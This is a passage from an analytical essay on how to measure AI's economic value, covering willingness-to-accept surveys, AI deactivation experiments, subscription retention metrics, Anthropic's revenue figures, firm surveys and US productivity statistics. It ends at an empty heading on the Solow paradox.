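Warning parents about possible harms didn't reduce what they would pay for AI, but it increased their support for banning AI in schools, according to the working paper *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025). Chicago Booth's *Parents trapped between circuits* reports that a fifth of the parents who supported a ban but allowed AI at home were afraid their children would fall behind.

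The objection is strongest where people compete, as they do for marks or jobs. If every applicant uses AI to polish a cover letter, nobody gains an advantage, but anyone who stops will look worse than the rest. The objection is much weaker for a family translating a tax letter, who benefit whether or not their neighbours use AI. Many everyday uses, such as looking things up, also have little to do with competition. But people who use AI at work tend to value it more, and they may partly be using it to keep up with colleagues. A survey could measure this by asking AI users how much they would want to be paid to give it up if everyone else did too.

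### What happened when people gave up AI

The survey relies on people's guesses about a month without AI, but a few researchers have had people actually go without it. The largest of these experiments, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI for either two weeks or one day. The researchers paid participants $40 a week, or a proportional amount for the single day. They used a browser extension to block 36 AI services and checked ChatGPT accounts for forbidden messages.

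Participants who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely than the one-day group and saw more people in person. The fall in loneliness was about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is small compared with the differences between participants at the start. Their emotional state and the hours they worked didn't change detectably. People may have got less done in the same hours, so this result doesn't show that AI had been useless at work.

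Most participants had used ChatGPT mainly to get things done, not for company. In the two-week group, about 8% of those who described how their social lives had changed said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI. AI can therefore replace unpaid help, which isn't counted in any company's sales. Users may also not notice what they lose when they stop asking each other questions, and their WTA would then overstate how much AI benefits them.

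The experiment has weaknesses. In the one-day group, 26% dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group, and about a fifth of those who finished the two weeks broke the rules at least once. The study also took only people willing to stop for $40 a week, or about $170 a month. That excluded the people who contribute most of the surplus in the Stanford survey, so the study can't show how they would cope.

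Recruitment also provides a rough check on the survey's hypothetical answers. The researchers screened 7,900 ChatGPT users and report that 2,895 were willing to stop using it in exchange for $40 a week. If all 7,900 considered the offer, only 37% accepted it, whereas the Stanford curve predicts that about three-quarters of AI users would. This suggests people may want more money when the offer is real. But accepting also meant installing tracking software and answering many questionnaires, and some people probably refused for those reasons alone.

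*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), a smaller diary study in South Korea, examined the experience of going without AI chatbots. Eleven frequent users each received about $48 to stop using them for four days and record each moment when they wanted to use one.

Neither experiment varied the payment, so neither can measure what AI is worth in dollars. That would require making people real offers of many sizes to give up AI, as the Facebook study did for Facebook. Researchers could use blocking software like that of Zhao and colleagues to check whether people who accepted an offer stopped using AI.

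### Adding the benefits to GDP

GDP-B is an attempt to put this kind of value alongside the official statistics, with the B standing for benefits. In the simpler of its two versions, economists add the payment that would make up for losing a free product to ordinary GDP:

total income = GDP + *m* × number of users

where *m* is the yearly payment per user. For Facebook in 2017, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a median of $42.17 a month, or about $506 a year. Multiplied by 202 million users, that adds $102 billion to a GDP of $19.39 trillion. Counting Facebook this way raises average US growth between 2003 and 2017 by about 0.05 percentage points a year. The second version also includes the surplus from Facebook's arrival, using an estimate of the price at which nobody would have joined, and raises growth by 0.11 points.

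For AI, $172 billion is a little over half a percent of US GDP, which is now about $31 trillion. This share isn't directly comparable with Facebook's seemingly smaller contribution, because the AI figure uses the mean and the Facebook figure uses the median. With the median of $11.48, AI would add only about $16 billion, less than a sixth of the Facebook figure. The GDP-B researchers chose the median for Facebook so that a few extreme answers wouldn't dominate, and such answers have just as much influence on the AI total.

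Converting a monthly payment into a yearly one adds another uncertainty. The AI study suggests that losing AI for a year could cost users more than twelve times as much as losing it for a month, because the loss might become harder to bear. But in the researchers' earlier surveys about Facebook, the yearly value was only about ten times the monthly one.

Some economists object that GDP is supposed to measure production, not well-being. Brynjolfsson and colleagues agree, and say that is why a separate measure is needed. Paul Schreyer of the OECD has suggested treating households as producers who combine free software with their own time. GDP already leaves out other household production, such as cooking and mowing the lawn. Those activities change slowly, so leaving them out has little effect on measured growth. But the value of AI to its users may have risen by more than half in a year.

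Double counting is also a bigger problem for AI than it was for Facebook. If an accountant uses an AI assistant to serve more clients, GDP already includes the extra fees. The accountant's WTA may include the resulting higher pay, so adding WTA to GDP could count part of the gain twice.

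## How do product analysts tell lasting use from curiosity?

Product analysts tell lasting use from curiosity by looking at behaviour, mainly at who comes back and who keeps paying. National surveys of AI's value don't show whether people will keep using a particular company's app. The distinction is harder to make for AI than for most software, because publicity brings in many people who only want to see what a product can do. *Retention Is All You Need* (Rodriguez and Immerman, 2025) calls them "AI tourists".

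### Why early totals mislead

Suppose two apps each gain 100,000 new users a month. App A loses half of each group's remaining users every month. App B loses 70% of each group after the first month and keeps the rest for good.

| Month | Active users, App A | Active users, App B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 150,000 | 130,000 |
| 3 | 175,000 | 160,000 |
| 4 | 187,500 | 190,000 |
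| 12 | about 200,000 | 430,000 |

App B gains more lasting users than App A, though anyone choosing between them in month three would probably pick App A. At that point App A has more users, and it keeps 50% of newcomers after a month, compared with 30% for App B. App A stops growing near 200,000 users because it then loses 100,000 a month, as many as it gains. App B adds 30,000 lasting users every month. If both apps stopped attracting newcomers after a year, App A would have about 3,000 users six months later, and App B would have 360,000.

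A retention curve shows the difference sooner. Analysts group people by the month they signed up and plot the share of each group still active one, two and three months later. App A's curve runs 50%, 25%, 12.5% and on towards zero, while App B's drops to 30% and stays flat. By month three, App B has kept a larger share of its first group, even though App A's totals are higher. Steep early drops were common before today's AI apps existed, as Chen described in *New data shows losing 80% of mobile users is normal*.

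Real curves rarely go completely flat. Rodriguez and Immerman, investors at Andreessen Horowitz, found that revenue from a group of customers most often levels off around the third month. They therefore divide the group's revenue at month 12 by its revenue at month three. App A scores 0.2% on this measure and App B scores 100%. The measure excludes customers who left before month three, so a product that lost 95% of its customers by then could still get a perfect score. For this reason, they also track sales and marketing spending per customer remaining at month three.

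Some retention curves turn upwards again. Rodriguez and Immerman say ChatGPT's does because people who had stopped using it came back as it improved. People who sign up later can also be less loyal than early users. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) found this on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, where people who found early that a model met their needs tended to stay, while later users more often moved on to the next model.

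### Frequent use and first payments

The ratio of daily to monthly users measures how often people use a product. If 100 people open an app during a month, and 23 of them do so on an average day, the ratio is 23%. That could mean all 100 open it about once every four days, or that 20 open it daily and the other 80 only once. If those 80 then leave, the ratio rises to 100% even though the app has lost most of its users. The ratio also undervalues products that people need only occasionally, such as a translator for tax letters, and agents that work in the background without their owners opening the app.

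The newsletter openscout argues that people pay for AI out of curiosity, whereas nobody pays for business software such as Salesforce that way. Conversion, the share of users who start paying, can therefore reflect curiosity too, even though it looks like stronger evidence of lasting use. *The AI churn wave*, by Poyar, suggests that this happens partly because every AI answer costs the supplier money, so AI companies ask for payment early, before users know whether they need the product.

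Conversion also depends heavily on how an app charges. RevenueCat's *State of Subscription Apps 2026* (2026) found that apps requiring upfront payment turned 10.7% of downloads into paying customers within 35 days, compared with 2.1% for apps with a free version. After a year, the two groups had kept almost the same share of their annual subscribers, 27% and 28%.

### How AI apps compare with other subscriptions

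RevenueCat's report covers more than 115,000 apps, about a quarter of them built around AI. The company sells tools for managing subscriptions, so it benefits when developers worry about losing subscribers. Nearly all the data come from apps that use its tools.

| Median app | AI apps | Other apps |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads that lead to a free trial | 8.5% | 5.6% |
| Downloads that lead to a payment | 2.4% | 2.0% |
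| First-year revenue per paying user | $30.16 | $21.37 |
| Subscriptions refunded | 4.2% | 3.5% |
| Monthly subscriptions still active after a year | 6.1% | 9.5% |
| Annual subscriptions still active after a year | 21.1% | 30.7% |

AI apps are better than other apps at selling subscriptions, but they keep a smaller share of them. On annual plans, AI apps lose 79% of subscriptions and other apps lose 69%. The share AI apps keep is therefore about a third smaller, but their loss rate is only about 14% higher, so RevenueCat's headline that they lose subscribers 30% faster overstates the gap.

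Price may explain part of the difference. AI apps probably charge more, since they earn 39% more per paying user in the first month. Among all apps, expensive ones kept 23% of annual subscribers while cheap ones kept 36%, and expensive apps also gave more refunds. A photo filter with a few hundred subscribers counts as much in the medians as an assistant with millions, so the medians are weak evidence about ChatGPT.

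In a follow-up study of 3,519 AI apps, RevenueCat found that the best 30% kept 30.7% of their annual subscriptions, the same as typical non-AI apps. But the best non-AI apps also do better than typical ones. Most of the gap between the best and worst AI apps opened at the first renewal, when about 58% of monthly subscribers renewed at the best apps, compared with 30% at the worst.

RevenueCat blames poor retention on a "one-and-done" problem, in which someone pays to turn a selfie into a professional headshot and then has no reason to return. That customer may have got what they wanted, but in the retention figures they look the same as someone who was only curious. Other customers cancel and later return. In productivity apps, 36% of people who cancelled a monthly plan restarted it within a year, compared with 20% across all categories.

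Keeping a subscription doesn't prove use either. Only 39% of monthly renewals came from subscribers RevenueCat counted as active, meaning they had opened the app in roughly the previous two weeks. Some of the rest may have used the app on another device, but many had probably forgotten to cancel. Other people lose subscriptions they wanted to keep because a payment fails, for example when a card expires. Failed payments cause about a third of cancellations on Google Play.

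### Do customers spend more over time?

Business customers rarely pay one fixed price, so analysts track money as well as people:

net revenue retention = this year's revenue from last year's customers / last year's revenue from those customers

Suppose ten customers each paid $100 last year. Five leave, three still pay $100 and two now pay $400. Revenue from the group rises from $1,000 to $1,100, so net revenue retention is 110%, even though half the customers have left. Gross revenue retention, which ignores increases, is 50%. The two measures can differ widely in consumer AI, where Moore found that a tenth of spenders account for about half of spending.

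In 2025, Poyar and ChartMogul, which sells subscription analytics, compared about 3,500 software companies. The roughly 200 companies built around AI had a median gross retention of 40% and a net retention of 48%, compared with a net retention of 82% for ordinary business software. AI products that cost more than $250 a month had a net retention of 85%, while those under $50 had 32%. Cheap AI products attract more people who are just trying them, but expensive ones also tend to be better integrated into a company's work, so raising the price wouldn't by itself keep customers.

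The AI companies' gross retention also rose from 27% in January to 40% in September. Poyar suspects that many of the customers who signed up out of curiosity had left by then.

Anthropic is an extreme case. In June 2026, PitchBook (2026) estimated its net revenue retention at 140% to 170%. Anthropic's stock market filing later put the figure at about 900%, according to Sacra, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending nine times as much. Many of them had probably only been experimenting a year before, so their spending started low. Higher spending by the remaining customers could also have offset departures. The figure would be the same if customers who had provided half the revenue left and the rest spent 18 times as much.

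Those customers could also cut back quickly. Usage charges made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. At the end of September the company had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, equal to about two months' sales at the rate Sacra estimates for October.

### What it costs to keep them

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers. A $20 subscription that uses $12 of computing has a margin of 40%, whereas margins on ordinary software often exceed 80%. Margin matters here because a company can keep customers by selling below cost, but they may leave when it raises the price.

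Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, reports that Anthropic earned about 40 cents for every dollar it spent on computing and infrastructure in early 2025, and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. The figure fell to $1.72 in the third quarter, according to Sacra, mainly because Anthropic bought expensive short-term capacity. This spending includes training new models, so the ratio gives only a rough lower limit on gross margin. If all the computing had gone to serving customers, 42% of third-quarter revenue would have been left for other costs. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* had estimated the margin at 44%.

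Anthropic's customers as a group therefore pay more than it costs to provide the computing they use, although some heavy users on flat-rate plans may not. Leaving out training costs also makes the company's finances look better than they are, because it has to keep training new models to stop customers from switching to a rival.

### Asking users directly

The marketer Sean Ellis devised a survey question that a company can ask before it has a year of data: "How would you feel if you could no longer use this product?" Ellis's rule of thumb is that a product is ready to grow if at least 40% of users answer "very disappointed". The question resembles the willingness-to-accept question but leaves out money, so the answers don't show whether a user would give up the product for $5 a month or would need $500.

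A low score is more informative than a high one. Kromatic's *Product Market Fit Survey* explains that a score below 40% probably means a product hasn't found its market, but a score above 40% doesn't guarantee that it has. One reason is that companies usually survey active users, which excludes everyone who tried the product and left. App A could score well every month among the few people still using it.

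Small samples also make survey scores imprecise. Kromatic's *6.4 Product-Market Fit Survey* recommends at least 30 responses, and more than 100 for a score that a company can defend. A score of 40% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points with 30 responses, and still about 10 with 100.

### Trial budgets, empty seats and circular revenue

Many companies first pay for AI from a trial budget, which funds experiments they expect will sometimes fail. Start-ups may count these payments as annual recurring revenue, or sales that should repeat every year. Poyar describes contracts that let customers leave after three months, and 70–80% of those customers do. Suppose a start-up signs ten such contracts at $120,000 a year and announces recurring revenue of $1.2 million. If eight customers leave after three months, the start-up will have collected $300,000, and its recurring revenue will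 fall to $240,000.

Unused seats can hide the same weakness for longer. A seat is a licence for one employee, and companies often buy them for whole departments. Deloitte, for example, has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees, but that number doesn't show how many use it. If a firm pays $20 a month for each of 1,000 seats and only 300 people use theirs, it pays about $67 per actual user. It could cancel the other 700 seats at the next renewal without affecting those users, but until then the supplier's revenue retention shows no loss. For customers on annual contracts, Rodriguez and Immerman advise tracking use instead.

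When a company charges by use, customers don't pay for seats nobody uses, but paid use doesn't always show that a product is useful. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who broke its rules. Fried (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* that some outside experts attribute much of this revenue to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers.

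Discounts make demand look stronger than it is at full price. In RevenueCat's data, introductory offers often brought in 65% to 99% of new paying users at the weakest apps, but close to none at the strongest.

AI companies also buy from their own investors. According to InterCapital, Amazon agreed in April 2026 to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, which committed to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over ten years. Some of Amazon's cloud revenue may therefore be money it invested in Anthropic. Anthropic's sales to other companies are still real. Nearly half of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but the customers buying Claude there are largely other businesses.

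Start-ups can pass investors' money along in a similar way. One that sells a $20 subscription and pays an AI lab $30 to serve it adds $30 to the lab's revenue, but only as long as its investors cover the loss.

### From pilot to dependency

A customer piloting a product has come to depend on it when stopping would disrupt their work. The best evidence is what customers do when continuing gets harder, such as renewing at full price from an ordinary operating budget or switching off the system that the AI product replaced. The developers who stayed out of METR's trial rather than work without AI were dependent on it.

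By June 2026 many companies were complaining about the cost of AI. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies, which found that "the value didn't arrive" after they invested in AI. Yet Anthropic's revenue kept growing the next quarter, so its customers as a group had not cut their spending.

Half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, but that doesn't prove they depend on it. Fried reports that those customers spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on Anthropic in the third quarter, which is little enough to come from a trial budget.

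Customers can also depend on AI without depending on one supplier. Sacra reports that companies often use both Anthropic and OpenAI, and move work between them as new models come out. Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to stronger rival models. A lab's revenue retention can therefore fall even as its former customers use more AI.

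### Users taken from a rival

None of these measures shows where the users came from. Suppose App B is a copy of an older app, and all 430,000 of its users switched from the original. Its retention curve would look the same as if they had never had such an app before. A student who switched from Chegg to ChatGPT in 2023 and still uses it every day is an ideal customer by all these measures, even if the homework help is no better than Chegg's.

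To tell whether a product offers new value or replaces existing software, analysts need to test for substitution, first by asking what users would do if the product vanished. One of the seven questions in the full version of Ellis's survey, according to Lean B2B, asks what people would use instead. Companies usually quote only the share of users who would be very disappointed, but that group's answers about alternatives are more useful for judging new value. If most of them name another assistant or the app they used before, the product has probably won them from a rival, but if most can't name anything, it is more likely to be a novel application.

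## Do company accounts and productivity statistics show a gain?

Customers can depend on an AI product without producing more because of it. Suppose legal research takes up a fifth of the hours worked by a law firm's lawyers, and AI halves the time they spend on it. A trial could confirm this saving. The firm then needs 10% fewer hours for the same cases, but its accounts may not improve. If it bills by the hour and charges clients for fewer hours, its revenue falls. If it uses the spare hours to win cases from a rival, its profit rises and the rival's falls.

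National statistics add up both firms, so gains that one takes from the other cancel out. But legal services make up only about 1% of the American economy, so a 10% improvement there would raise total output by about 0.1%, too little to detect in the quarterly figures. Although economy-wide evidence comes closest to measuring whether society gained, it is the weakest evidence on whether AI was the cause.

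### How many firms use AI

The Census Bureau regularly surveys a sample of about 1.2 million US businesses. Fortune reported in December 2026 that, according to the survey, about a quarter of businesses use AI, as do more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. Late in 2025 the Bureau broadened its question from AI used in producing goods or services to AI used in any part of the business. The broader question itself raised the figure, so comparisons with earlier years exaggerate the growth.

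Most American businesses are tiny, and this average gives a café with four staff the same weight as a bank. Surveys that reach larger firms find much wider use. In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people for the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June. About 89% said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function, such as marketing, but an organisation can qualify if just one team uses a chat assistant. In a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all.

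### What executives report

In the McKinsey survey, 80% of people who used AI at work said it had improved their own productivity. Only 37% of respondents said it had contributed anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier. About 6% called the impact significant and credited AI with at least 5% of profit.

The 37% is a share of people, not companies, and is based on their judgment rather than audited accounts. Nearly three-quarters of the respondents who used AI in their own jobs were executives or senior managers. They probably know their company's profits better than most employees do, but many will also have approved the spending on AI.

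Flat profits are weak evidence that AI is useless, because the time it saves individual workers often doesn't raise profits. Suppose a company has 500 employees, a payroll of $50 million and an operating profit of $10 million. AI saves each employee one hour in a 40-hour week, so the saved time is worth $1.25 million a year. If the company neither sells more nor cuts its wage bill, its profit falls by $180,000, the annual cost of subscriptions at $30 a month per employee. If it turned all the saved time into lower labor costs, its profit would rise by almost 11% after subscription costs. Even then, rivals with the same tools might force it to cut its prices, which would pass the gain to its customers.

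More respondents reported savings inside particular departments. Among those whose organisations used AI in supply chain management, 41% said it had cut costs there over the past year, though most put the cut at 10% or less. For software engineering, where coding agents should help most, the share was 33%.

A survey with a more representative sample found less evidence of a gain. *Firm Data on AI*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), reports a survey of almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Their firms were drawn from different sizes and industries to represent each economy. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on either employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives used AI for only about an hour and a half a week on average.

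Those executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Such forecasts are probably too high. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce within a year, but in 2026 only about half as many reported that it had.

Individual executives make far larger claims. Courtenay Brown (2026), in *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy*, describes several from a Federal Reserve conference that November. Max Levchin, who runs the lending company Affirm, said AI had made its engineers five times as productive and cut the cost of new features by 80%. These two figures amount to one claim, since an engineer who works five times as fast needs a fifth of the time per feature. Erik Wexler, who runs the Providence hospital system, said AI scribes saved some doctors two to four hours a day on paperwork.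 In the Wisconsin trial, the average saving was about half an hour. Both figures can be true if Wexler was describing the doctors who saved the most time, but the effect on the hospital's accounts depends on the average.

Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe said that twice as many new businesses were launching on its platform each week as a year before. This has some independent support. According to the International Center for Law & Economics, Cai and colleagues found that more first-time founders started companies after ChatGPT's release, and with smaller teams. But a count of new businesses, like a count of new apps, doesn't show how many find customers.

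### What company accounts show

Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, looked for AI's effects in the accounts of the large American companies in the S&P 500 index. Wheatley (2026) reports the results in *Apollo analysis shows no one besides the biggest tech giants is seeing...*. At Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla, revenue per worker rose from about $550,000 in 2022 to almost $800,000 in 2026, and profit margins rose too. At the other 493 companies, both stayed roughly flat.

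The success of the seven companies is weak evidence that using AI is profitable. Nvidia sells the chips, and Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft rent out computing power, so much of their new revenue comes from other companies' spending on AI.

The flat line for the other 493 companies is more relevant, but it averages heavy users of AI with firms that barely use it, so a real gain at a tenth of them could easily disappear. Revenue per worker is also a poor measure of productivity. If Slok's figures are in current dollars, inflation alone should have pushed them up since 2019, and a flat line would mean that each worker was selling less in real terms, even though official productivity grew by about 2% a year over the same period. The analysis does rule out a large, general rise in the profitability of big companies that buy AI.

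Slok adds that mainstream companies are pulling back from AI spending because they see it as a cost. The McKinsey survey only partly supports this. About a fifth of respondents said operating costs had constrained their use of AI, but most expected their organisations to invest more.

### The claim that 95% of pilots return nothing

In August 2025, news outlets reported that 95% of companies' AI pilots had produced no return. This is the most quoted figure about AI in business, but the evidence for it is among the weakest. It came from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from NANDA, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The report was based on interviews at 52 organisations, a survey of 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and a review of more than 300 publicly announced AI projects.

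The 95% failure rate uses an odd denominator, because it counts organisations that never ran a pilot as failures. For AI tools built for a specific task, 60% of organisations had looked into one, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into successful use, so the failure rate among those that ran a pilot was 75%. The rate was far lower for general chat assistants, at about 20%, since about 50% of organisations had piloted one and 40% had put one into successful use.

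"No return" also overstates the evidence. A tool counted as a success only if users or executives said it had made a marked and lasting difference to productivity or profit. A pilot that was still running, or that saved time nobody had measured, would have counted as a failure.

The sample was also small. Five per cent of 52 organisations is fewer than three. Even in a random sample, three successes out of 52 could plausibly reflect a true rate from about 1% to 16%, and people who agree to answer questions at a conference are not a random sample. NANDA also develops infrastructure for AI agents, and the report recommended more adaptive, agent-like systems as the remedy.

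A company could judge its own pilot much better by first choosing the number it hopes to change, such as the days needed to close the monthly accounts, and then giving the tool to a randomly chosen half of its teams.

### What payroll and tax records show

Government and payroll records don't depend on anyone's memory. The best-known study to use them is *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), which surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and late 2024. The workers came from 11 occupations that seemed likely to be affected by chatbots, including accounting, teaching and software development. The study linked their answers to official records of pay and hours, and compared how these changed for workers who had taken up chatbots and those who hadn't.

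The researchers found no effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and could rule out an average effect larger than 1%. A revised version of the paper could rule out only effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's release. Users said chatbots saved them about 3% of their working time, and the researchers estimated that only 3% to 7% of such gains reached workers' pay. Those figures imply a rise in earnings of between 0.1% and 0.2%, which is too small for a study of this size to detect.

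But the study measures pay and hours, not output, so a Danish accountant who serves more clients in the same hours for the same salary would look unchanged in these records. The study shows that workers had not gained or lost much by the end of 2024, which is a narrower finding than the common summary that AI had done nothing. It also predates the wide use of coding agents.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) studied US records from the payroll company ADP. According to the International Center for Law & Economics, they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 16% relative to trend after ChatGPT appeared, while employment of older workers held steady. They measured which jobs AI could affect, not which employers used it, so other causes are possible, such as the end of technology firms' heavy hiring during the pandemic. Even if AI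 was the cause, fewer junior staff would raise productivity only if output held up, and the payroll data don't include output.

One study, *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025), does connect AI use with output, using Census records on tens of thousands of manufacturers. It found that productivity fell by 1.3 percentage points on average after firms adopted AI, though the earliest adopters later did better than similar firms. Most of that AI was older technology, such as systems that spot faulty parts or predict when a machine will break, so language models may have effects of a different size.

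### From one task to the whole economy

In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten proved a result that links savings on individual tasks to the productivity of a whole economy. For AI, it takes this form:

gain in TFP ≈ share of GDP affected × cost saving on that share

Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined. Suppose a country spends $100 on production, and $5 of that goes on tasks that AI can do 20% more cheaply. It saves $1 and can use the freed labour and capital to make 1% more of everything. The amount spent on a task already reflects how much the economy relies on it, so the details of who supplies whom don't matter.

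Acemoglu (2025), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, used this result to estimate AI's effect over ten years. His calculation needs four numbers:

- Tasks exposed to AI account for 19.9% of the economy.
- Firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those tasks within ten years.
- AI saves 27% of the labour cost of a task, the average from two trials, one with professional writers and one with customer support agents.
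- Labour makes up about 53.5% of the total cost of the tasks.

Multiplying the first two numbers gives the share of GDP affected, 0.199 × 0.23 = 4.6%. Multiplying the other two gives the cost saving, 0.27 × 0.535 = 14.4%. Together they imply a productivity gain of 0.046 × 0.144 = 0.66% over the whole decade. Acemoglu thinks even that is too high, because the trials covered tasks with clear right answers, which AI learns more easily than tasks that depend on context and judgment.

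The 23% is the input that most needs updating. It came from a study of how often a computer vision system would be cheaper than a person at visual inspection, and the price of a given level of AI performance has since been falling 13-fold a year. No one has measured the share of exposed tasks for which firms now use AI, but Gallup's August 2026 figures for how many employees use it are a rough substitute.

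| Share of exposed tasks done with AI | Source of the share | TFP gain over ten years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | Acemoglu | 0.66% | 0.07 points |
| 32% | Employees who use AI at least a few times a week | 0.9% | 0.09 points |
| 53% | Employees who use AI at least a few times a year | 1.5% | 0.15 points |
| 100% | Every exposed task | 2.9% | 0.29 points |

The estimates in the Gallup rows are probably too high for today, since someone who uses AI every week still does many exposed tasks without it. They may be too low as ten-year forecasts because use is still rising. The last row gives the upper limit, where firms use AI wherever they can. Even then, with Acemoglu's other inputs, AI would add less than 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

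The ceiling rises only if the tools improve or AI can help with more tasks. The International Center for Law & Economics cites the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group, which assumes that AI affects 10% of GDP at first and 15% after two decades, and that labour savings rise from 25% to 40%. With those inputs and Acemoglu's labour share, the same formula gives a gain of 1.3% at first and 3.2% after two decades. Economists at Goldman Sachs forecast in 2023 that AI would raise global GDP by 7% over ten years. The executives' forecast of 1.4% over three years works out to about seven times Acemoglu's rate per year. Most of the disagreement is about how many tasks AI will reach and how soon, and trials of single tasks can't settle that.

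The formula measures only the gains from cheaper ways of doing what the economy already does. It gives no value to a novel application, because that application starts with no share of GDP. It also leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up research and so lead to other inventions. Acemoglu's estimate is therefore best read as the value of AI as a cheaper substitute, and people who expect mostly new products and discoveries have good reason to reject it as a forecast.

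Hulten's result is also exact only for small changes, because large ones alter the shares. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, made a related argument at the Fed conference, where he predicted that both utopians and doomers would find AI's economic effects disappointing. He divides the economy into industries that change quickly, such as technology and media, and industries where regulation and weak competition slow change, such as health care, education and housing. If each group accounts for half of spending, and productivity grows by 4% a year in the first and not at all in the second, overall productivity growth is 2%. As the first group's products get cheaper, people spend a larger share of their money on doctors and rent. Once the first group is down to 30% of spending, overall growth is only 1.2%, even though that group's productivity is still growing by 4% a year.

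### What the US figures show

American productivity is growing faster than it did before the pandemic. Output per hour at businesses outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Times of Oman's article on the official release, *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). An annual rate is the growth that would result if the quarter's pace continued for a full year. Growth from a year earlier, a less erratic measure, was 2.1%.

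| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| 2007 to 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| 2024 | 3.0% |
| 2025 | 2.2% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

The 2024 figure and the preliminary 2025 figure come from CME Group's *US: Productivity and Costs*. The last figure comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

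The timing of the productivity pickup does not fit AI well. Batten, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, dates the pickup to the beginning of 2023, when ChatGPT was a few weeks old and hardly any firms had built it into their work. If AI had been the main cause, productivity growth should have risen as more people used AI, but growth was slower in 2025 and 2026 than in 2024. Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June 2026, also conclude that the pickup mostly reflects causes older than generative AI and that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far. They still expect the effect to be large eventually.

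A second explanation is the boom in data centres. Spending on them and the equipment inside them runs at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimates the boom's effect on GDP using the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy. By the third quarter of 2026, the spending was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but about 1 point of that went on imported equipment, which doesn't count towards American GDP. The build-out had therefore raised GDP by only about 0.3%. The accompanying rise in share prices made people feel richer and spend more, which brought the total to about 0.6%.

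Very little of that can explain the faster productivity growth. The build-out took off in mid-2024, well after productivity growth had begun to pick up. Spread over the two years since, 0.6% is less than 0.3 points a year, and some of it came from people working more hours, because unemployment also fell by about 0.3 points. However, Furman's simulation leaves out whatever the new computers themselves add to production. The boom also hasn't made the rest of industry much bigger. The Kansas City Fed's *Has the Investment Boom Expanded U.S. Productive Capacity?* finds that nearly all the growth in manufacturing capacity has been in computers, communications equipment and chips, which make up about 3% of manufacturing output. Furman sees early signs that AI is raising productivity, but calls them "debatable and not large".

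The third reading is that the business cycle explains some of the gain. Economists interviewed in Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) point to strong spending combined with weak hiring. In the third quarter, output grew at a 3.7% annual rate while hours worked grew by 0.1%. Under these conditions, existing staff do more work, and some of the resulting productivity gain usually disappears once hiring recovers.

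But AI could be one reason firms can manage without hiring, and the national totals would look the same whether or not it is. A breakdown by industry would help, since AI's effect should be largest where people use it most. In the third quarter, manufacturing productivity grew at a rate of only 0.3%, so the gains came mainly from other industries, where most office work is done. But one quarter is far too short a period to rely on.

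Revisions make small effects even harder to see. Early in 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025. This revision and a strong final quarter raised average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. That 0.2-point increase is about three times what Acemoglu expects AI to add each year. If he is right, the official figures will probably never show AI's effect clearly. The lack of a clear effect so far is consistent with both his forecast and one twice as large.

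### The Solow paradox and the J-curve

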